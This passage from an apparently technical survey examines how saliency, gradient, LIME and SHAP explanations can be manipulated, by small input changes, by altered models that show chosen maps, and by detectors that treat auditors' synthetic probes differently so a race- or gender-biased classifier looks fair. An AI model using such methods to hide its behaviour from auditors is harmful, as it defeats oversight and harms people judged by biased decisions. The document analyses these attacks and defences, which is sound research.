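Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) flips as well. On the line from the baseline to (1.00, 0.99), x1 is the larger input all the way, so it gets the whole score of 1.00. On the line to (0.99, 1.00), x2 gets it. Methods that sample a wider region change much less:

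| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| On-off LIME, equal weights | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.495 and 0.505 |

A network needs only one ReLU to compute max(x1, x2), as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), and the gradient of this function changes abruptly where x1 = x2. Image classifiers have many such boundaries, and researchers have shown that a deliberately chosen small change to the input can cross enough of them to change the whole saliency map.

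### The first demonstration

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, were the first to show this. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small pretrained network classified correctly. For each one, they searched for the change that most altered the attribution map without altering the predicted class, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tested input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10.

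All three kinds of map changed greatly, with little effect on the network's confidence. For a photograph of a trailer truck, small changes to the input shifted the focus of each map to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to change. Even with random noise of the same size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average.

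They trace the effect partly to the number of pixels. In a model g(w·x), which applies a nonlinear function g to a weighted sum of the pixels, a small change δ in the image changes the gradient for every pixel by the same proportion, about (w·δ) g″/g′. If each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For d equal weights that form a vector of length 1, that sum is √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph. This fits their finding that CIFAR-10 maps were harder to change.

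But this model can't produce a different-looking map, because every slope changes by the same proportion. The ranking stays the same, and Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total before comparing, which cancels the change. A map can change shape only if the model responds to at least two different directions, as max(x1, x2) does.

Deeper networks respond to many directions in the input. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the class score fastest, and they describe the two as orthogonal. This is unsurprising, because almost any two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are close to orthogonal, but it helps explain how a map can change so much while the prediction stays the same.

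### Matching a map chosen in advance

Ghorbani and colleagues mostly tried to make a map differ from the original. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made the map match a target of their choice. They searched for a barely visible change to the image that would bring the map close to the target while keeping the network's outputs close to their original values. In one example, the resulting map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

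Their main experiment used VGG-16 and 100 ImageNet images for each of six methods: input gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution (which multiplies the weights by learned patterns during backpropagation). For each run, they picked two photographs at random and altered one so that its map would resemble the other's. For instance, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was about 0.001. They got similar results with three other networks, and with LRP on CIFAR-10.

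Changes aimed at the map itself succeeded against guided backpropagation, even though its maps had barely moved when Nie and colleagues altered a photograph to change the prediction.

More recent experiments extend the finding to newer models and to attackers who cannot see the model's weights. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) used only the predictions and explanations of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer to change their saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP (a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines). The average change in confidence in the predicted class was mostly less than 5%.

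In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) did the same for CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. Their maps score each patch of the image by its similarity to a description, without using gradients. On ImageNet, the most highlighted patches before and after the change overlapped by only about 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means identical, while no probability changed by more than 0.004.

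Small changes to text can also change an explanation. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) used LIME to explain why a classifier had diagnosed peptic ulcers from a patient's description of symptoms. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking of important words, although the diagnosis stayed the same.

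### Why the gradient can turn so sharply

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect with geometry. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface S, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to S at every point, so if its direction changes a lot over a short move along S, S must bend sharply there.

Their theorem concerns the gradient scaled to length 1, written n(x), which preserves the relative importance of the pixels. For two nearby inputs p and q on S,

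‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λmax| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q).

- **λmax** is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on the nearby part of S. It measures how fast the perpendicular direction turns per unit of distance. A circle of radius r has a curvature of 1/r.
- **d(p, q)** is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route from p to q that stays on S. It can be much longer than the straight line between them.
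- **β** measures how sharply the network's units bend. The theorem replaces each ReLU with a softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as β grows.
- **C** depends on the weights. It combines products of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices and divides by the length of the shortest gradient on the nearby part of S.

The theorem also requires the nearby part of S to be connected and the gradient there never to shrink to zero.

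For a ReLU network, S can have a kink wherever it crosses a crease. The curvature at a kink is infinite, so the theorem puts no limit on how far the gradient can turn there. For max(x1, x2) with an output of 1, S has a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The two inputs from the start of this section lie 0.01 from the corner on either side, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees along a path of length 0.02 on S.

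Replacing the ReLU with a softplus rounds off the corner. With β = 10, the greatest curvature is about 7.1 and the path between the two inputs is about 0.014 long, so their scaled gradients can differ by at most 0.10, and the actual difference is just under that. With β = 1,000, the bound rises above 10 and is uninformative, because two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

The bound is probably just as loose for real networks, since C multiplies the sizes of the weights over all the layers, much like Khromov and Singh's upper bound on steepness. The theorem is more useful for identifying the cause. If a map changes completely between two nearly identical images with the same output, either S bends sharply between them or the route along S is long. The theorem also suggests smoothing the network as a defence, which a later section examines. The proof covers only gradients,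 so the evidence for the other five methods is experimental.

### A changed map can be correct

An attribution method may be correct even when a small change to the input changes its explanation. For tiny changes, only x1 affects the output of max(x1, x2) at (1.00, 0.99), and only x2 affects it at (0.99, 1.00). The gradient is right at both inputs, and a method that gave the same slopes at both would be wrong for at least one. Ghorbani and colleagues write that saliency correctly captures the sensitivity at each input, and that the network is the fragile part.

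Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) extend this objection in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. A two-class classifier would keep its label half the time even if it reasoned at random, so an unchanged label, which researchers often treat as a sign that the model's reasoning has not changed, is not enough to show this.

To show that a model's reasoning can change while its predicted label stays the same, they built a two-stage classifier of film-review sentences. The first stage selects about 20% of the words and the second sees only those, so anyone can check which words the prediction used without an attribution method. They then searched for near-synonyms that would change the selection but not the prediction. When they could replace up to 10% of the words, for 31.8% of the sentences they found a version where the classifier used none of the words it had originally selected. When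 they could replace up to 20%, they found one for 50.5%.

This network has to keep or drop each word entirely, so an ordinary network might change more gradually. It also keeps only about four words of a 20-word sentence, so a complete switch replaces only about four words. Still, the experiment shows that a model can reach the same answer from different evidence after a change that a reader would hardly notice.

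The CLIP experiment may be another example. For two of the three networks on ImageNet, the vector that summarises the whole image had a cosine similarity of only about 0.81 to the original image's vector, where 1 means the same direction. The probabilities barely changed, but the model was evidently processing the two images differently.

The objection successfully defends the gradient, but it does little to help someone who relies on the map. If two scans look identical to a doctor and have very different but correct saliency maps, the map of one is a poor guide to how the model treats the other. The defence is also hard to extend to guided backpropagation, because its scores are not slopes or contributions, so there is no independent quantity to check a changed map against.

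### How much the maps really change

A second dispute is about how to measure changes in an explanation. If a map highlights a line one pixel wide, and a small change to the image shifts that line sideways by one pixel, the two maps look the same but have no top pixels in common.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that measuring only the exact overlap between top pixels makes random noise look like a strong attack. They instead count a top pixel as preserved if it lies close to a top pixel in the other map. When they used Ghorbani and colleagues' method to alter integrated gradients maps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the exact overlap was near 40%. Counting immediate neighbours raised it above 90%.

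Part of that rise would occur even if the maps were unrelated. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the test used the top 100. Two random sets of 100 pixels would have an exact overlap of about 13%, but about two thirds of the pixels in one set would match or neighbour a pixel in the other. On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues compared the top 1,000 pixels. Under random noise, allowing a distance of up to three pixels raised the score for integrated gradients on a ResNet50 from 26% to 71%. By the same rule, two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 image would score about 62%. Exact overlap is too strict, but the looser measure can make unrelated maps look similar if their top pixels are scattered.

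They also showed people pairs of maps for photographs of flowers, one from the original image and one from an altered copy. About 70% of the responses agreed with the more lenient measure and 30% with exact overlap. However, the 70% is not the share of people who saw no change, because it includes people who saw a difference but could relate the maps to the image, and people who preferred the altered image's map.

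Ghorbani and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. Random noise changed small patches of their maps but left the overall shape intact, and the distance the map's centre of mass moved better matched the change people perceived. The results of Dombrowski and colleagues are the hardest to dismiss on these grounds, because a shift of a few pixels can't turn the map of a dog into that of a cat.

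### What a fair test would hold fixed

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to separate weaknesses in the attribution method from weaknesses in the model. They count two inputs as similar only if both the inputs and their logits for the predicted class are close. For each image, they train a generator to produce similar inputs and measure how much the attribution scores change on average.

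One study compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a chest X-ray dataset. An existing measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the badly trained one. The study's own measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

A test of the method alone should give a stable ranking, but differences in the size of the scores could also produce one. Their definition uses the raw distance between two lists of scores, so a method that produces larger numbers will tend to look less robust on any network. They also let the logit differ by as much as 5, which multiplies the odds of the predicted class by about 150 if the other logits stay the same. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the outputs much closer than that.

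Even a perfect match in the logit would not be enough to test the method alone. The two inputs to max(x1, x2) are close and have identical outputs, so they count as similar, and we would blame the gradient for a change in the function. The model would also have to respond in the same way to changes around each input. The plain gradient can never fail a test with this condition, because the model's response to small changes determines it completely. For integrated gradients, the responses would have to match along the whole line from the baseline to the input.

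LIME can fail because of its sampling noise. Burger and colleagues measured this noise by varying only the number of altered copies, from 1,000 to 7,000, and comparing each explanation with the one produced at the default of 5,000. Average similarity was 82% and 84% on two text datasets and 71.5% on a third, which had longer documents. A test of LIME should count only the instability beyond what sampling causes. Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using just 500 copies, and *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) warns that earlier experiments may have underestimated LIME's stability.

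When a test compares models instead of methods, the initial distance between the explanation maps and their targets also matters. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with different degrees of resistance to input changes that alter the prediction. They then tried to move each network's maps towards target maps. The most resistant network's maps ended up almost twice as far from their targets as the ordinary network's, but they had also started almost twice as far away. The manipulation removed about 40% of the initial distance in the ordinary network and 38% in the most resistant one.

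They also plotted an input loss landscape in which the height is the distance between the map and its target, rather than the classification error. This landscape was no flatter for the more resistant networks, so making a network's predictions harder to change does not necessarily protect its maps.

### When an explanation ought to jump

Many researchers still treat stability as a basic requirement. For example, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) takes as one of its axioms that a valid explanation changes smoothly under small, non-adversarial variations. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that stability can conflict with a common use of explanations, showing people how to get a better decision.

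In their definition, an explanation provides recourse if, whenever the person can improve the output by enough, moving in the direction of the explanation's scores can also improve it by enough. They prove that, for any reasonable definition of "enough", there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse everywhere and change continuously with the input.

The function x² of a single feature shows why. Suppose a person can change x by at most 1 and needs to raise the output by at least 1. From x = 0.1, moving up to 1.1 raises the output by 1.2, but moving down to −0.9 raises it by only 0.8. The score must therefore be positive at 0.1 and, by the same reasoning, negative at −0.1. A continuous score would have to pass through zero at x = 0, where it would give no direction even though moving by 1 either way would succeed.

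SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations change continuously with the input, as Fokkema and colleagues note, so neither method can provide recourse for every model. For the model x², both give a score of 2x, which is zero at x = 0, where the person could do well by either increasing or decreasing x.

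## Models with the same predictions and different explanations

Someone can also change an explanation by altering the model instead of the input. Two models may give the same prediction for every real input and still have completely different attribution maps. In the simplest case, the models agree on every possible input.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax computes the probability of class c as exp(fc) / Σ exp(fj), where the sum runs over all the logits. Adding t to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(t), so the probability doesn't change. t can be any function g(x) of the input, as long as every logit gets the same one. Srinivas and Fleuret point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding g(x) changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, and that whoever builds the model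 can choose g freely.

Suppose the running example is the "approve" logit of a loan model with two classes, and the "reject" logit is always 0. At (2, 1) the logits are 1.1 and 0, which gives a 75% probability of approval. Adding 7x1 to both logits gives 15.1 and 14, and the probability stays at 75%.

| Quantity explained at (2, 1) | Scores for x1 and x2 before | Scores after adding 7x1 to both logits |
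|---|---|---|
| "Approve" logit, slopes | 0 and 0.1 | 7 and 0.1 |
| "Approve" logit, integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.0 and 0.1 | 15.0 and 0.1 |
| Probability of approval, slopes | 0 and 0.019 | 0 and 0.019 |
| "Approve" logit minus "reject" logit, slopes | 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.1 |

A shift can also hide a feature. Adding −0.1 x2 to both logits would reduce the score for x2 to zero, because the model's dependence on x2 would move to the "reject" logit, which the explanation does not cover.

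Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They added a multiple of the network's activity in the top left corner of its last pooling layer to every logit. They then applied Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image by combining the activations of a late layer with their gradients. Maps computed from the logits had marked a soccer ball or a dog before the change, and marked the top left corner of the photograph after it. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

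Further training would not undo the shift, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. For the same reason, Lerma and Lucas think ordinary training could conceivably produce such a shift by accident.

The altered maps accurately describe the logit, but it is a mistake to read them as explanations of the decision, which depends only on the differences between logits. This also limits what implementation invariance can guarantee. Integrated gradients gives equal scores to networks that compute the same function. These two networks compute the same probabilities but different logits, so the guarantee covers them only if the method is applied to the probabilities.

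Logit gradients look sensible on ordinary networks, even though they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because exp(fc) behaves like a rough, unnormalised density, a measure of how typical an image is of class c. The gradients would then show which changes make the image more typical of its class, rather than what separates that class from the others. They trained several versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, varying how well this implied density matched real images. Versions with a better match produced clearer saliency maps.

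They also tested the maps by replacing the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average value and measuring how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the two better-matched networks identified the pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This is surprising if a network's gradients are supposed to be the best guide to its decisions, and it fits the suggestion that gradients partly reflect what images look like. However, the better-matched networks were less accurate, at 72.2% and 76.6%, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network.

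### What probabilities fix

Explaining the probability removes the effect of a logit shift completely. The slopes of log pc are

∇fc − Σ pj ∇fj.

Adding ∇g to the gradient of every logit adds ∇g to the first term. It also adds ∇g to the sum, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the two additions cancel. LIME usually explains probabilities, so adding g to every logit doesn't change its scores.

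The drawback of explaining probabilities is that they saturate. In a two-class model with a gap of 10 between the logits, the gradient of the probability is about 22,000 times smaller than the gradient of the gap. Some evidence suggests that the choice between logits and probabilities affects how well the methods work. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that methods in the integrated gradients family do better on logits, while results for plain gradients fluctuate between the two. According to the paper, published work often fails to make clear which output it explains.

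The difference between two logits seems a better choice than a single logit or a probability. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it, and it doesn't flatten as one probability approaches 1. The user has to name a second class, but people usually want a comparison, such as "why approve rather than reject?"

None of these choices helps if the altered model changes the probabilities only slightly, or changes them only for inputs that never occur, where the changes can be much larger. The ripple from the section on input gradients can be added to a probability as easily as to a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the loss and its slopes are close to zero for a confident prediction, so even a small disturbance can outweigh them.

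### A bank that hides the role of gender

Anders and colleagues use the tax rule from the first section (taxes are always 0.4 times income) to disguise a sexist loan model. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender, 0.1 for income and 0 for taxes, so gender largely decides the outcome.

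For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes equals zero, so the bank can add any multiple of it to the weighted sum without changing any decision. Adding 1,000 times (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights gives (0.9, 400.1, −1000). The table shows both models applied to a woman with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in taxes.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original slopes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
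| Altered slopes | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | |
| Original gradient times input | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Altered gradient times input | −0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | −0.85 |

Both models give her a 30% chance of approval and a man with the same income and taxes a 72% chance. But gender's share of the total absolute gradient-times-input score falls from 95% to 0.2%. Integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline gives the same scores, since the model is linear before its final step.

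The bias is poorly hidden, because the score for gender is still −0.9 and only looks negligible next to two enormous scores that nearly cancel. Anders and colleagues rescale each explanation so that the sizes of its scores add up to 1, which hides the fact that the gender score hasn't changed. A reader who knew that taxes depend on income could add the last two scores, get 0.05, and recover the original explanation. The example also works only if the tax rule holds exactly. If the woman paid 0.199 instead of 0.2, the altered model's sum would rise by 1, and her chance of approval would jump to 54%.

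Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified, and they used synthetic applicants because the licences of two real credit datasets did not let them publish results from that data. The example still shows how models with the same predictions can have different explanations. The two models agree when income and taxes rise together, as they do for real applicants, and differ only off the data manifold. For instance, a rise of 1 in income and 0.4 in taxes adds 400.1 − 400 = 0.1 to the sum.

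### The general theorem

Anders and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for any classifier with bounded slopes, if real data lie on a smooth manifold of d dimensions in an input space of D dimensions, with d much smaller than D. Choose any target map for each real input. Another classifier then exists that gives exactly the same outputs everywhere on the manifold, and so has the same training and test error, but whose gradients match the target maps with a mean squared error of at most d/D. (The bound applies after rescaling the maps so that no score is larger than 0.5 in size.)

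The proof separates the d directions that run along the manifold from the D − d directions that lead off it. The coordinates z1, z2, … measure how far an input is from the manifold in each of the off-manifold directions. Adding v1 z1 + v2 z2 + … to the classifier doesn't change its output on the manifold, because every z is zero there, but it changes the slope in each off-manifold direction by the corresponding v. In the bank example, z is 0.4 × income − taxes, and v is 1,000. A curved manifold has different off-manifold directions at different points, so the proof makes this change separately in many small patches and blends the results smoothly.

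Only the d slopes along the manifold can then differ from their targets. Each adds a squared error of at most 1, so the mean squared error over all D slopes is at most d/D.

The bound is tiny for images. Given the first section's estimates of intrinsic dimension, it is at most 43/150,528 (about 0.0003) for ImageNet and 13/784 (about 0.017) for MNIST. For the bank's table it is 2/3, which is too large to guarantee anything. This construction is therefore much more limited on tables with few columns than on photographs.

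Even for images, "any target map" needs qualification. The slopes along the manifold stay fixed, so the altered model must respond as the original does to every change that real images undergo. If real photographs vary in overall brightness, for instance, the slopes of all the pixels must add up to the original model's response to brightness. The bound is also weak for maps with only a few bright pixels. It allows a total squared error of up to d, which could be 43 for ImageNet, whereas the squared values in a map with a single pixel at 0.5 total only 0.25.

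The theorem covers input gradients, gradient times input and the basic version of LRP, but not integrated gradients. It also guarantees only that a suitable function exists, and that function might have been too complicated for a network of ordinary size.

Anders and colleagues altered networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 so that every attribution map would show the number 42. On test images, the structural similarity between the maps and the target image of the 42 was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The same altered network produced the 42 with input gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

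The paper reports a change in accuracy of about 0.2 percent. Its detailed results match this figure for MNIST and FashionMNIST, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points, from 92.5%. The networks therefore came close to the exact agreement in the theorem but did not reach it. Projecting the gradients onto the estimated data manifold, a defence discussed in the next section, made the maps of the original and altered networks look similar again. This supports the claim that most of the change lay in directions in which real data do not vary.

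### Larger vision models

Anders and colleagues built on an earlier experiment by Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, which altered the ImageNet classifiers VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, mainly to change their Grad-CAM and LRP maps. The maps of some altered networks highlighted the frame of every photograph, while those of others avoided the regions that had originally scored highest. The changes also appeared on 10,000 validation images that had not been used to alter the networks. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

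The most ambitious version was meant to swap the explanations of two classes. In composite pictures of an elephant and a fire truck, the map for "elephant" would mark the fire truck, and the map for "fire truck" would mark the elephant. The swap worked in about 95% of the test pictures for LRP maps on VGG19. It almost never worked on DenseNet121, though some of the example maps became less clear.

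Heo and colleagues tested whether a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had altered now relied on the frame of the picture. They disturbed parts of the image in the order of each map's scores. Following the original map's order hurt the original and altered networks almost equally, so both still relied on much the same regions. Following the altered map's order did less damage than a random order. If importance is measured by the effect of removing a region, the altered map was therefore wrong about the altered network.

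The altered input gradients are still the true slopes of the altered model, so this check doesn't show that they are wrong. But few people who look at a saliency map want to know about slopes along directions in which photographs don't vary.

SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues could make its maps for VGG19 highlight the frame only by lowering accuracy by around 10 percentage points, even when they counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top five. This is probably because SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, so the altered slopes had to persist over a whole region to affect the map. Adversarial training, by contrast, didn't prevent manipulation of Grad-CAM maps.

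### Text models

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues produced a similar effect in classifiers based on BERT, a widely used text model. They combined each classifier with a smaller network that gives the classes nearly equal scores but has large gradients for chosen words, such as the first word of the text. The original classifier then determines the prediction, while the smaller network mostly determines the gradient. The combined model gave the same prediction as the original for 99% of examples in a sentiment task and 98% in a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

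The table shows how often the first word received the highest score, before and after the change.

| Task | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Questions about a passage | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
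| Profession from a biography | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

These scores come from the gradient of the loss, which a logit shift can't change, so using probabilities instead of logits would not have helped.

Integrated gradients barely changed, probably because it measures accumulated change along a path. In the running example, the ripple changes the slope for x1 sharply but changes the integrated gradients score by less than 0.001, because the ups and downs cancel along the path. A network with steep slopes and a nearly constant output has much the same effect. Wang and colleagues instead credit implementation invariance, since the original and combined models compute almost the same function, but plain gradients are also implementation invariant and they changed completely. SmoothGrad changed too, which suggests that the misleading slopes kept their direction across the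 noisy copies of the input.

Integrated gradients does not always resist manipulation. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original sentiment classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 48% of sentences. Anders and colleagues also changed its maps by altering image networks.

In the biography task, the classifier had to tell surgeons from physicians. Wang and colleagues removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make the classifier rely on gender. Under gradient times input, pronouns such as "he" and "her" originally scored 15% above the average word. After the manipulation, which moved the scores to common words such as "the", they scored 56% below it, so an auditor could have missed the reliance on gender. An auditor using integrated gradients would still have noticed the pronouns, which scored 43%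 above average before the manipulation and 54% above it afterwards.

### LIME and artificial people

LIME sends the model altered copies of an input instead of using slopes, and nearly all of these copies are artificial. If it varies a bank applicant's income and taxes independently, hardly any of the copies will satisfy the tax rule linking the two. A model could treat such copies differently from real applicants, and LIME's explanation would reflect how the model treats the copies.

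Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that behave differently on real inputs than on the altered copies LIME uses to explain predictions. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, also uses altered copies. Each model contains a classifier that decides by race or gender alone, a harmless classifier that uses an unrelated feature, and a detector that sends realistic inputs to the first and all others to the second. The detector works because the copies differ from real data. When Slack and colleagues plotted criminal defendants' records with LIME's copies of them, the two formed clearly different clouds even after compression to two dimensions.

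They used three datasets: COMPAS, which has the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida; a dataset on crime in 1,994 US communities; and a dataset on 1,000 German loan applicants. They made separate models for LIME and for SHAP. The second and third columns show how often the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first, and the last two show how often each model agreed with the biased classifier on held-out real cases.

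| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Agreement, LIME model | Agreement, SHAP model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one defendant in COMPAS, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0 and its coefficient for a made-up, irrelevant feature went from 0.0 to 0.42, even though the model's prediction still depended only on race.

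In the LIME results, the model makes the same predictions as the biased classifier on all real cases, yet its explanations differ. In the SHAP results, the model departs from the biased classifier in a quarter of real cases. This makes it less biased, so some of the change in its explanations is justified.

The setup also favoured the construction. Slack and colleagues ran LIME without its default ranges and added Gaussian noise to every column. A column for race that should contain 0 or 1 might then contain 0.37, which makes a copy easy to recognise. They didn't test the default version, which draws more plausible values for each column but can still combine them implausibly.

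#### When the construction fails

If the detector can't tell copies from real people, the biased classifier also handles the copies, and the explanation ranks race as the most important feature. On COMPAS, the models reliably misled LIME once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, exceeded about 0.8. They began to affect SHAP's explanations at about 0.45, but hid the bias completely only when the detector was very accurate. More realistic sampling should therefore make the bias harder to hide.

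The construction worked equally well against LIME for kernel widths from a fifth of the default to somewhat above it. However, models built to produce misleading LIME explanations failed to do the same with SHAP.

SHAP was also harder to manipulate because its scores are complete. When no single feature can account for the whole difference between a prediction and the average prediction, the scores tend to spread over several features. When the harmless classifier combined two features instead of using one, the attack kept race from ranking first in only 67% of COMPAS cases.

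Checking how well LIME's linear function fits the altered copies does not protect against this manipulation, because the harmless classifier produces the outputs for those copies, and a simple function may fit them very well. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the same construction to test measures of explanation quality. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well.) A good measure should give the misleading explanations a low score. AXE, the measure the paper proposes, always ranked the correct explanation above the others in these tests.

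### Misleading several methods at once

Wang and colleagues recommend using several attribution methods, since a model built to mislead one may not mislead another. They left open whether a single model could mislead all of them. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) come closest to showing that one can. On four tabular datasets, they reduced the slope of a network's output with respect to one sensitive feature, such as gender, age or race. The feature dropped in the rankings of six methods: input gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SHAP and LIME. In a dataset of US census records, LIME ranked gender among the top five features for about 4,000 people before the change and about 29 after it.

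The altered models also disagreed with the originals on 7% to 19% of test cases, depending on the dataset and feature, and their test accuracy was about 2 to 6 percentage points lower. With that much disagreement, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in the feature's attribution scores came from hiding the model's use of the feature and how much came from the model using it less.

A model can depend on a two-valued feature even if its slope with respect to that feature is small. If gender is −1 or 1, the function 0.9 × min(1, max(−1, 2 × gender)) has a slope of zero at both values, but switching gender from one value to the other changes the output by 1.8. This is another example of saturation, and integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 would still give gender a score of 0.9 or −0.9. Dimanov and colleagues found that their altered models were more accurate than models trained with the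 sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that the altered models had not simply stopped using the feature.

They also argue that a low score for gender is poor evidence of fairness, even when the score is correct and nobody has tampered with the model. For example, a model might ignore gender and approve people on the basis of one other feature. Every method would correctly give gender a score of zero. But if the model approves both of the men who deserve a loan and rejects the only woman who does, it treats deserving men and women as differently as possible. In their experiments, lowering the scores sometimes made the model's decisions fairer and sometimes less fair, with no consistent pattern.

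### Explanations from an interested party

All these constructions require control over the model, and a developer looking for bugs has no reason to build one. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of debugging a cooperative context, in which everyone wants the explanation to be informative. In an adversarial context, such as a dispute over a rejected loan, the bank supplies both the model and the explanation, and benefits if the customer finds nothing to contest. A provider's use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing.

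A provider may be able to change an explanation without tampering, through choices it can defend as reasonable. Bordt and colleagues list the attribution method, its settings, the type of model and the reference data as such choices. They trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain them quite differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In another example, changing only the reference data, from one group of people to the whole population, moved almost all of the importance from one feature to another.

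The same freedom exists for counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. Bordt and colleagues used an ordinary model of German credit data and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a provider can pick whichever valid explanation suits its goals. This choice is hard to challenge because each explanation would be true.

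Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model to check the provider's explanations no longer needs them and should test the decisions directly. Access to the source code and training data would expose some deliberate manipulation, but it would not show which of several reasonable explanations is right.

Their conclusion that the explanations become useless at that point is a little too strong, because an examiner might still run attribution methods they choose themselves to decide where to look first. But the main argument is convincing, and the examples above support it. The bank's altered model still gives men a 72% chance of approval and women with the same income a 30% chance. The biased classifiers of Slack and colleagues give one answer to every African-American defendant in COMPAS and the opposite answer to everyone else. A table of real decisions by race or gender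 would reveal both biases, even if the explanations look innocent.

However, the examiner has to choose the test cases carefully, because a model that recognises LIME's artificial copies may also recognise invented applicants and treat them fairly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that providers can selectively alter a model's outputs to deceive auditors who see only those outputs. Records of decisions about real people are harder to fake this way, because the provider has already acted on them.

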